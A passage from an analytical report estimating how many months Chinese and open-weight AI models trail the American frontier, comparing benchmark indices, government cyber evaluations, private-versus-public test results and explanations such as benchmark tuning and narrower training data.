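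Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, has built open models himself and argues that they are good for society. Just after K3's launch in July 2026, he wrote that the gap had shrunk from a "debated 6-9 months" to "say 3-5 months". This was a judgement rather than a calculation, but it fits K3's ECI. In his view, DeepSeek achieved R1 by being unusually quick to adopt a new technique, while Moonshot achieved K3 by doing well at the ordinary work of improving data, algorithms and training at a larger scale. If he is right, K3's success should be easier to repeat than R1's.

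Lambert's longer-run estimate, in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, is much wider. It puts open models 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones throughout their history and describes the gap as remarkably stable. According to Axios, American AI leaders and policymakers were reassured before K3 by estimates of 6 to 12 months. The lower half of that range agrees with the ECI for early 2026, but a 12-month estimate at that point would have needed evidence from outside the index.

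### One score for many skills

Critics point out that a single score, or a single estimate such as "five months behind", can hide large differences between skills. K3 came first in Arena's front-end coding tests but solved only about 39% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, where some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%, as The Decoder reported.

K3's best result does not count towards its ECI. The index includes only benchmarks scored between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out Arena-style ratings, which have no fixed maximum. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field.

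Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's ability using only the benchmarks in one field. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

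The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and refits the index before calculating the separate scores.

A mathematics or software score can be based on as few as two benchmarks, so one odd result can change it a lot. Epoch AI also scales the scores so that every field improves at the same overall pace as the general index. They can therefore show that one company's models are unusually weak at mathematics, but not that AI in general is improving faster at mathematics than at software.

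Measurements in individual fields nevertheless show similar lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two from autumn 2026. In October, GLM-5.3, the best open model on the cybersecurity index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In September, open models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

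The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own comparison on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro came between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Overall, the institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was a little longer on cyber ranges, where a model must carry out a long attack on a simulated network.

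Hacking and furniture assembly have little in common, yet both show a lag of about half a year, so the figure is unlikely to be just an accident of averaging. Some skills are exceptions. K3 had no lag in front-end coding in July 2026, but it was more than seven months behind on FrontierMath.

A harder problem for the index is that developers can train specifically for well-known tests. There is some evidence that the makers of open models do this more aggressively, and Epoch AI warns that its figures could therefore understate the gap.

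## The case that the gap is larger than it looks

The argument that the American lead is larger than it looks starts with developers training their models for well-known tests. Chinese models have often done worse on tests their developers couldn't train them for, and American companies have models that outsiders can't test at all. Public scores could therefore understate the lead. New American restrictions in the autumn of 2026 also led to a prediction that the lead would grow.

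Most of the test results behind this argument come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI runs its own tests instead of collecting the scores developers report.

### Level in exams, behind at work

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update and V3.1) with four American ones. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

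Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, slightly more than GPT-5's 91.8%. It trailed GPT-5 by three points on graduate-level science questions and scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, against GPT-5's 73.5%. K2 Thinking could answer exam questions about as well as a leading American model from three months earlier, but it was much worse at some long tasks that require software tools.

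### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

CAISI (2026) found the same pattern when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks across five domains in April 2026, the month of the model's release. Scores are the percentage of tasks solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
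| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

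On the five science and mathematics tests, V4 Pro was never more than six points behind GPT-5.5, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four of them. On three others it was more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5:

- CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking puzzles.
- PortBench asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, then runs hidden tests on the result.
- ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles.

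CAISI gave every model the same basic agent software and the same token budget, which was one million weighted tokens for CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The weighting fully counts the tokens a model writes and discounts those it reads. CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it rented, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was working properly.

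CAISI combined the results using item response theory and found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI read the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report as implying a lag of only about two months.

V4 Pro's lag was probably close to China's overall, although Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher on the ECI. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found that K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 performed comparably to V4 on most public benchmarks, and that the best Chinese models were much closer to each other than to American ones.

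### What 460 points mean

CAISI's statistical model gave GPT-5.5 a rating of 1,260, Opus 4.6 a rating of 999 and V4 Pro a rating of 800. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task:

ratio of odds = 3^(difference in rating ÷ 200)

GPT-5.5 was rated 460 points above V4 Pro, so by the formula its odds of solving a task were 12.5 times as high. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the scale slightly differently, with 400 points multiplying the odds by ten, which makes the ratio 14. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio could be from about 10 to 18.

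Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 14 times the odds doesn't mean 14 times as many solved tasks. The effect depends on the difficulty of the task:

| Chance that V4 Pro solves the task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 60% |
| 50% | about 93% |
| 90% | about 99% |

V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 look nearly the same on easy tasks, which helps explain how V4 Pro could equal GPT-5.5 on one set of competition problems and still be far behind overall.

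V4 Pro's rating was also close to the 749 of GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's small, cheap models. The smaller model's rating had a margin of error of 46 points, so CAISI's tests could barely distinguish the two.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

The eight-month figure depends heavily on three tests. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Averaging the nine scores this way gives GPT-5.5 83% and V4 Pro 63%. CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 together account for about 18 points of that 20-point gap. Without them, the gap would be less than five points.

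Outsiders can't fully check PortBench, because CAISI built it, keeps its tasks private, and as of May had not published a detailed description of how it works. Leaving out PortBench alone would only reduce the gap from 20 points to about 17. ARC-AGI-2's questions are also private, but they belong to a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, and CTF-Archive-Diamond is public.

A bigger weakness is that CAISI estimated V4 Pro's full score of 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond from results on only some of the puzzles. This is the only test in the cybersecurity domain, and it contributes almost eight points to the gap, more than any other test.

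Another objection is that CAISI isn't neutral, since it works for the US government. When it published its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", and CAISI described itself as a key part of NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI. A tester with that mission could lean towards tests on which American models do well.

CAISI replies that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. If so, it could not have dropped a test because V4 Pro did well on it, but it could still have started with a set that suited American models. CAISI was also less even-handed in one chart, which compares the benchmarks DeepSeek chose with only the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro was behind.

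CAISI also changed its benchmarks between evaluations. For its July assessment of GLM-5.2, which used 15 benchmarks, it dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests that had hurt V4 Pro most, and added ExploitBench, a new hacking test. The two models' lags are therefore not strictly comparable, even with a promise not to change the tests after seeing one model's results.

CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

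The best reason to believe CAISI's V4 Pro result is that Epoch AI, which isn't part of the US government, found a similar lag of nine months on its ECI. An American bias at CAISI would not explain Epoch AI's finding.

### GLM-5.2 and a shorter lag

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity, both CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found it closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of only about four months.

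Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on that test, about the same as V4 Pro, while GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 was only about six points behind GPT-5.5.

This supports the claim that familiar coding tests make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. But CAISI's overall estimate of GLM-5.2's lag is no longer than the typical lag on the ECI. Someone who trusts CAISI over public benchmarks has good reason to reject a lag of a few weeks, but would still estimate one of roughly six to eight months for the spring and early summer of 2026.

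### Kimi K3's cybersecurity scores

The largest differences in scores come from a joint British and American assessment in July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

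The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps are longer and require more specialist knowledge, so these averages probably understate the gap. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven of ten.

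UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary because the way K3 was hosted limited them to a small selection of tests. K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone, and all 41 of the benchmark's tasks involve the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. K3 did not reach the most serious level of attack on any of the tasks, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20, so bad luck on a few tasks is unlikely to explain the gap. But K3 could be unusually weak on this one engine and do better on other software.

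A 44-point gap can reflect a fairly short lag. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 40.7% on ExploitBench, and that model was available by the beginning of May. K3, released in mid-July, was therefore at least two and a half months behind. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, whose cyber abilities resembled those of February's Opus 4.6, so K3's lag was probably less than five and a half months. This range is rough because the institutes ran the tests separately and their scores for GLM-5.2 differ slightly. It suggests that K3 was so far below the best American models mainly because those models had improved very quickly since the spring.

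### Models that outsiders cannot test

Every lag discussed so far is based on release dates, but companies have their models before they release them. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview internally for weeks before announcing it in April 2026. During those weeks, a comparison of public models would have underestimated what the best American lab could do.

A simple sum shows how much this matters:

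lag between labs = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

Chinese labs are further behind than release dates suggest only if American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release a working model. For example, if Chinese releases trail by six months, and American companies wait two months while Chinese companies wait one, the labs are seven months apart. If both wait equally long, the gap between the labs is the same as the gap between releases.

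CAISI later tested Mythos Preview alongside public models, so its scores show how much a public comparison could have missed:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |
| PortBench | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 89.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 75.3 |

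The hidden lead was real but uneven. Mythos Preview was far ahead on ExploitBench, even of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in late May. But it was about level with GPT-5.5 on PortBench and behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond. By early May, GPT-5.5 would have been a fair guide to the American frontier in general capability, but a poor one in developing software exploits.

Chinese companies may hold back their best work too. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, so the public model understates what Moonshot can build. The previous model had scored only 33%, so K3's weak results in July may also be a poor guide to Chinese cyber capabilities by the end of October.

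There is no good public record of how long Chinese companies keep finished models to themselves, so the last term of the sum is mostly guesswork. Unreleased models make a somewhat longer lag plausible, perhaps by a few weeks or a couple of months, but not a precise figure. They matter more for an American pause than for measuring the lag, because China would have to match the best model an American company had built by then, even if the company had never released it.

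### The nine-month forecast

In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The number appears to come from conversations inside DeepSeek. According to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, as summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, DeepSeek researchers discussed the gap internally in October. They estimated it at about three to six months and thought it could widen to nine if American companies shut off distillation completely.

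The forecast is an informal estimate by unnamed researchers, and it depends on a condition that may never be fully met. It also starts from a present lag of three to six months, which is shorter than CAISI's estimates from earlier in the year. The lag on the ECI had already passed nine months at the end of March 2026, so a nine-month lag would not be new.

Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports that DeepSeek's founder had given a much longer estimate in July, putting China's AI industry 6 to 18 months behind, mainly for lack of computing power. As the head of a Chinese lab, Liang knows a lot about what his competitors can do, and he is unlikely to understate his own industry's progress for no reason. But he also needs more chips, and blaming a long lag on a shortage helps him ask for them. His estimate covers the whole industry, so it may include chips and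 infrastructure as well as the quality of the best model.

More concrete signs of a slowdown appeared in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind schedule. The launch could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

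According to the same report, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Longer intervals would increase the average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose every major Moonshot model arrives five months behind, as K3 did on the ECI, and nobody else in China improves on it before the next one. With six months between releases, the lag grows from 5 months to 11 before the next launch and averages 8; with a year, it grows to 17 and averages 11.

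In practice the increase would be smaller, because other Chinese companies release models in between and Moonshot updates its own, as it did with K3.1 Pro three months after K3. Moonshot also hasn't lost all its foreign computing power yet. The American rule that threatens it took effect on 19 November and, Parekh notes, gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule's full effect on Chinese models is therefore unlikely to appear in test scores before spring 2027.

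## Why the estimates disagree

Analysts have put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, anywhere from two to nine months behind the American frontier. It matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives a lag of 2.2 months in yaroslavvb's series. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on hacking tasks. CAISI's nine benchmarks gave a lag of eight months, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives about nine. All four estimates use the same model and release date, so the differences must come from the tests and from how each analyst turned scores into months.

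### Public tests and private tests

Håvard Ihle, who runs a private coding benchmark called WeirdML, published the most useful study of this problem in May 2026. It compares open-weight models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten on the private ones. The lag was much the same for Chinese open models alone, except before July 2024, when it was notably longer.

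Ihle divides each benchmark's scale into thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the interval between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. If the same two models set the interval at several thresholds of one benchmark, Ihle counts it only once. The study has about 110 intervals. Ihle dates each one to the open model's release and draws a smooth curve through them.

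Ihle's average differs somewhat from the backward-looking lag, because it covers every gap that a new open model closes and counts how long each had lasted. An open model that makes a big jump crosses several thresholds on the same day, and closed models may have crossed the lower ones long before the higher ones. Under Ihle's rules, a score of 40% on ARC-AGI-2 would have given V4 Pro intervals of about five months at the higher thresholds and eight or nine at the lower ones. Its backward-looking lag at launch would be five months, but Ihle's average would include the longer intervals too.

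Secret questions therefore don't explain all of the difference between Ihle's estimate of eight to ten months and yaroslavvb's two or three. The difference between Ihle's own public and private figures needs another explanation, since Ihle measured the lag the same way for both.

The study's average includes only gaps that have closed. In August 2025, 11 months after o1-preview's release, no open model had caught up with OpenAI's o1 models on WeirdML, so that gap was left out. We therefore can't learn from the study how long open models will take to reach scores that only closed models have today.

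### Weak points in the study

Few benchmarks have tested every important model. If a benchmark omits the first open model able to cross a threshold, the measured interval ends only when a later model crosses it, which overstates the lag. Ihle had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether a missing model would have changed each interval much, and dropped the intervals where it probably would have. The human authors sometimes overruled Claude, but only to restore an interval.

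Benchmarks also tend to test more closed models than open ones. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run, and closed models have more chances of one because more of them are tested. As a result, some lags are measured from too early a date.

The estimates may also differ because of who runs the models. Testers with private questions don't want to send them to the developer, so Ihle, METR and Epoch AI use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. Some hosts have bugs that make open models perform slightly worse, and a small loss of quality is hard to detect. This would lengthen the measured lag mainly on private tests.

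Some companies have also had more exposure to the private tests than others. OpenAI has had access to Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems, and ARC-AGI questions have passed through closed-model companies' services during testing. This exposure could help American models cross thresholds early, which would exaggerate China's lag.

On four of the nine public tests, including MMLU and Terminal-Bench, the scores come largely from results that developers or other people submitted themselves, using different settings. A company can make its model look better by choosing favourable settings, even if it has never trained on the test questions. None of the private tests has this problem to the same degree.

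Ihle found the longest lag in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the longer lag could come from the subject, the secrecy or both. Most of these errors widen the measured difference between public and private tests, so the true difference is probably smaller than the roughly four months Ihle found.

### Why some tests flatter Chinese models

Test questions can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. An annual exam offers a check, because a model can't have trained on questions written after its training. In 2025 Artificial Analysis tested seven Chinese and 12 Western models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME mathematics competition. Human competitors found the 2025 exam no harder, but on average the Chinese models scored 21% lower on it and the Western models scored 10% lower.

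That evidence is suggestive but weak, because with so few models, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in eleven. Two other testers found smaller differences or none: GAIR got drops of 19% against 16%, and Vals got 11% against 11%. Results also varied a lot between companies. MiniMax's M1 lost 28% of its score, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B lost only 2%.

Developers can also tune a model for a popular test without seeing any of its questions. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how developers do this by building many practice environments that closely resemble the benchmark's tasks, then training the model in them. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, wrote that public benchmarks tend to be easier to overfit, and that users had made many complaints of this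 kind about Qwen 3.5. He allowed that errors in running the model might explain some of its odd behaviour.

Keeping questions private gives limited protection against such tuning, because developers still know the subject and the format. A little-known test may give more protection even if its questions are public. Two results fit this better than they fit memorised questions:

- CAISI's hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, yet V4 Pro scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5 on it.
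- The office-work test AA-Briefcase is private, yet Kimi K3 almost matched Claude Fable 5 on it.

If memorised questions were the main cause, V4 Pro should have done well on the first test and K3 badly on the second.

Another possibility is that Chinese companies train on a narrower range of material. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for K3's poor results in hacking. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, few of them would have covered advanced attacks, because Anthropic blocks such requests. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, did far better on a hacking test than its predecessor, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from the new model's training. A weakness that a company can fix within months looks more like missing training material than a lack of general ability, though the improvement doesn't show where K3's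 training data came from.

American companies may also have better data about ordinary work. Ihle points out that they probably have more business customers and more feedback from real use. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on that feedback.

Unfair test conditions probably explain much less. CAISI checked that V4 Pro was running properly and still found an eight-month lag. AISI used outside hosts and made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, yet it found a lag of only four to seven months. If bad hosting were the main problem, AISI should have found the longer lag.

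Narrower training data and tuning for popular tests are the best-supported explanations. They are hard to tell apart because a company that concentrates on coding benchmarks will also have less training material on, say, tax law.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on software tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2025 METR published results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models and concluded that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. It added results for Kimi K2 Thinking in November.

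The table gives each Chinese model's backward-looking lag at launch. The shorter figure is the time since the release of the first American model with a longer time horizon than the Chinese model, and the longer figure is the time since the release of the last record-setting American model with a shorter one.

| Chinese model | Release date | Time horizon | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 26 December 2024 | 18 minutes | 3.4–6.2 |
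| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 27 minutes | 3.0–4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May update | 28 May 2025 | 31 minutes | 5.7–7.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 58 minutes | 6.7–8.4 |

K2 Thinking only just passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 54 minutes, so its lag was probably near the top of its range. The estimates are rough. METR's confidence interval for R1's May update runs from 13 to 64 minutes. METR also spent only about one working day per model finding a good way to run the DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than it had spent on some other models.

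These results are now out of date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists no Chinese model added between K2 Thinking and May 2026, though METR warns against treating its coverage as complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks by November 2026.

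The blogger louismegatron argues that Chinese models can make up much of the difference in METR's tests by trying each task twice, and still cost less. If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

r = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A second attempt at a task helps a model less than it would if the attempts were independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt can help only with the mixed third. If the model succeeds half the time on those, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to about 58%, compared with 75% if attempts were independent. Somebody also has to work out which attempt succeeded.

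### Research mathematics and agents

K3 trailed American models by more than seven months on FrontierMath when it launched in July 2026, according to scaling01's comparison. This is one of the longest lags estimated for K3. OpenAI's access to the problems is unlikely to be the main reason for it, because some of Anthropic's models also did far better than K3.

SemiAnalysis found a much smaller gap in agentic work. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves in August 2026, trying to serve each open model as people would have served it at release. They divided the history of language models into three eras, chose benchmarks for each, and measured how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, with R1's May update. In the agentic era, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, with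 Kimi K2.6.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era, but there are only three eras, and the latest figure depends on which American model one starts from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and the first open model to beat it, GLM-5.2, came six months later. By that measure, the catch-up time would have fallen from 8.5 months to six, or by about 30% rather than half.

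K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined agentic benchmarks, but the team still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, but largely to the limits of benchmarks.

### Professional tasks

Surge AI's *Benchmarks* reports later results, from autumn 2026. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers and runs tests based on professional work. In its tax test, a model must complete 50 assignments using 1,789 files of client records, and passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria.

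| Work | Best American score | Best Chinese score |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Claude Opus 5.5, 42.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 17.0% |
| Tax | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 10.8% | Hy4 Preview, 1.6% |
| Healthcare | Claude Opus 5.5, 48.3% | Hy4 Preview, 6.4% |
| Senior software engineering | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 50.6% | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max, 16.7% |
| Spreadsheets | Gemini 4 Argon, 38.3% | GLM-5.3, 21.4% |

These gaps are far larger than the three points that separated K3.1 Pro from Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index in October. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro had scored above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on that index. On Surge AI's finance tasks, however, both models scored more than twice as high as K3.1 Pro.

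A large gap in scores can still mean a fairly short lag. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 18.3% on the finance tasks, slightly more than K3.1 Pro, which was released in October. K3.1 Pro is therefore at least four and a half months behind, and perhaps not much more, because the best American score on this test more than doubled between Fable 5 and Opus 5.5.

China's best model, K3.1 Pro, is missing from three of the five rows because Surge AI lists no score for it on the tax, healthcare or spreadsheet tests. American companies may also have bought training data for similar work, from Surge AI or its competitors. In senior software engineering, K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than models from two leading American companies, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, which both scored 16.1%.

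Chinese models come much closer to American ones on everyday questions. Surge AI runs a test in which doctors, lawyers and engineers grade the answers. The American model Fable 5 has a rating of 1,099 and the Chinese model K3 has 1,077, with overlapping error margins.

Evidence from actual users falls somewhere in between. Arena's Agent Arena tracks signs of success or failure in people's sessions with AI agents, such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. After more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall in November 2026, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

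### Is the lag growing?

In the spring of 2026, both CAISI and Ihle saw the lag growing. Ihle found that it was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and then grew on both public and private tests. The two sets share no benchmarks, so one or two odd tests are unlikely to explain the trend. METR's results also show the lag growing during 2025. On the ECI, the average Chinese lag was longer in the first eight months of 2026 than in 2025.

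Artificial Analysis data suggest the opposite, but the result depends heavily on the starting date. The lag in yaroslavvb's series peaks with DeepSeek V3, released 25 days before R1. A trend starting with V3 therefore begins near the longest lag on record, while one starting with R1 begins near the shortest.

Raschka's figures have a similar problem. The launch-day lag halved between R1 and K3.1 Pro, to 64 days, but six months before R1, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind. The launch-day lag for open models in general has therefore hardly changed since the summer of 2024, although it was longer in between. Chinese companies did improve over that period, replacing Meta as the leader among open models.

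Epoch AI put the average lag for open models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The two averages cover periods of very different length, so the increase is only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk to four to seven months, from six to ten in 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used other organisations' data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, and said the gap had narrowed over two years.

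But in hacking, the gap in ability with the best American models may have grown even as the time taken to match older ones shrank. GLM-5.2 had at best caught up with models from February 2026, and in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already made some of the largest advances AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat those advances.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from when the studies were done. Ihle's data and CAISI's V4 Pro result both date from the spring of 2026, soon after the Chinese lag on the ECI had peaked. GLM-5.2 and K3 came out in the following three months, and K3 cut that lag sharply. The lag most likely grew for about a year after R1 and then shrank in the summer of 2026. Lambert's February estimate of a steady gap of around six months describes the whole period better than a steady increase or decrease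 would.

There is less evidence for the months since September. Raschka's December figure for K3.1 Pro comes from a single index, and nobody has yet extended Ihle's comparison of public and private tests to K3.1 Pro.

### The main estimates side by side

In the table, "at launch" means the backward-looking lag on the day a model came out, and "average" means that lag averaged over a period. "Time to match" means how long followers took to reach a score after the leader did, which is the forward-looking lag measured in retrospect.

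| Date | Source | Models | Tests | Kind of lag | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | METR | Kimi K2 Thinking | Software tasks | At launch | 6.7–8.4 |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | Average | 7 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks | At launch | 8 |
| May 2026 | Ihle | Open models | Nine public benchmarks | Time to match | 4–6 |
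| May 2026 | Ihle | Open models | Eight private benchmarks | Time to match | 8–10 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models since January | ECI | Average | 4, or 6 by a stricter test |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | At launch | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | At launch | 4–7 |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 against Claude Opus 4.5 | Four agentic benchmarks | Time to match | 4.8 |
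| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | Four agentic benchmarks | Time to match | 6 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI's scores | Kimi K3 | ECI | At launch | 4.4–5.3 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI's scores | Best Chinese models since January | ECI | Average | 7.6 |
| November 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | At release of weights | 2.1 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Backward-looking, on 3 December | 3.1 |

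## How far better algorithms make up for fewer chips

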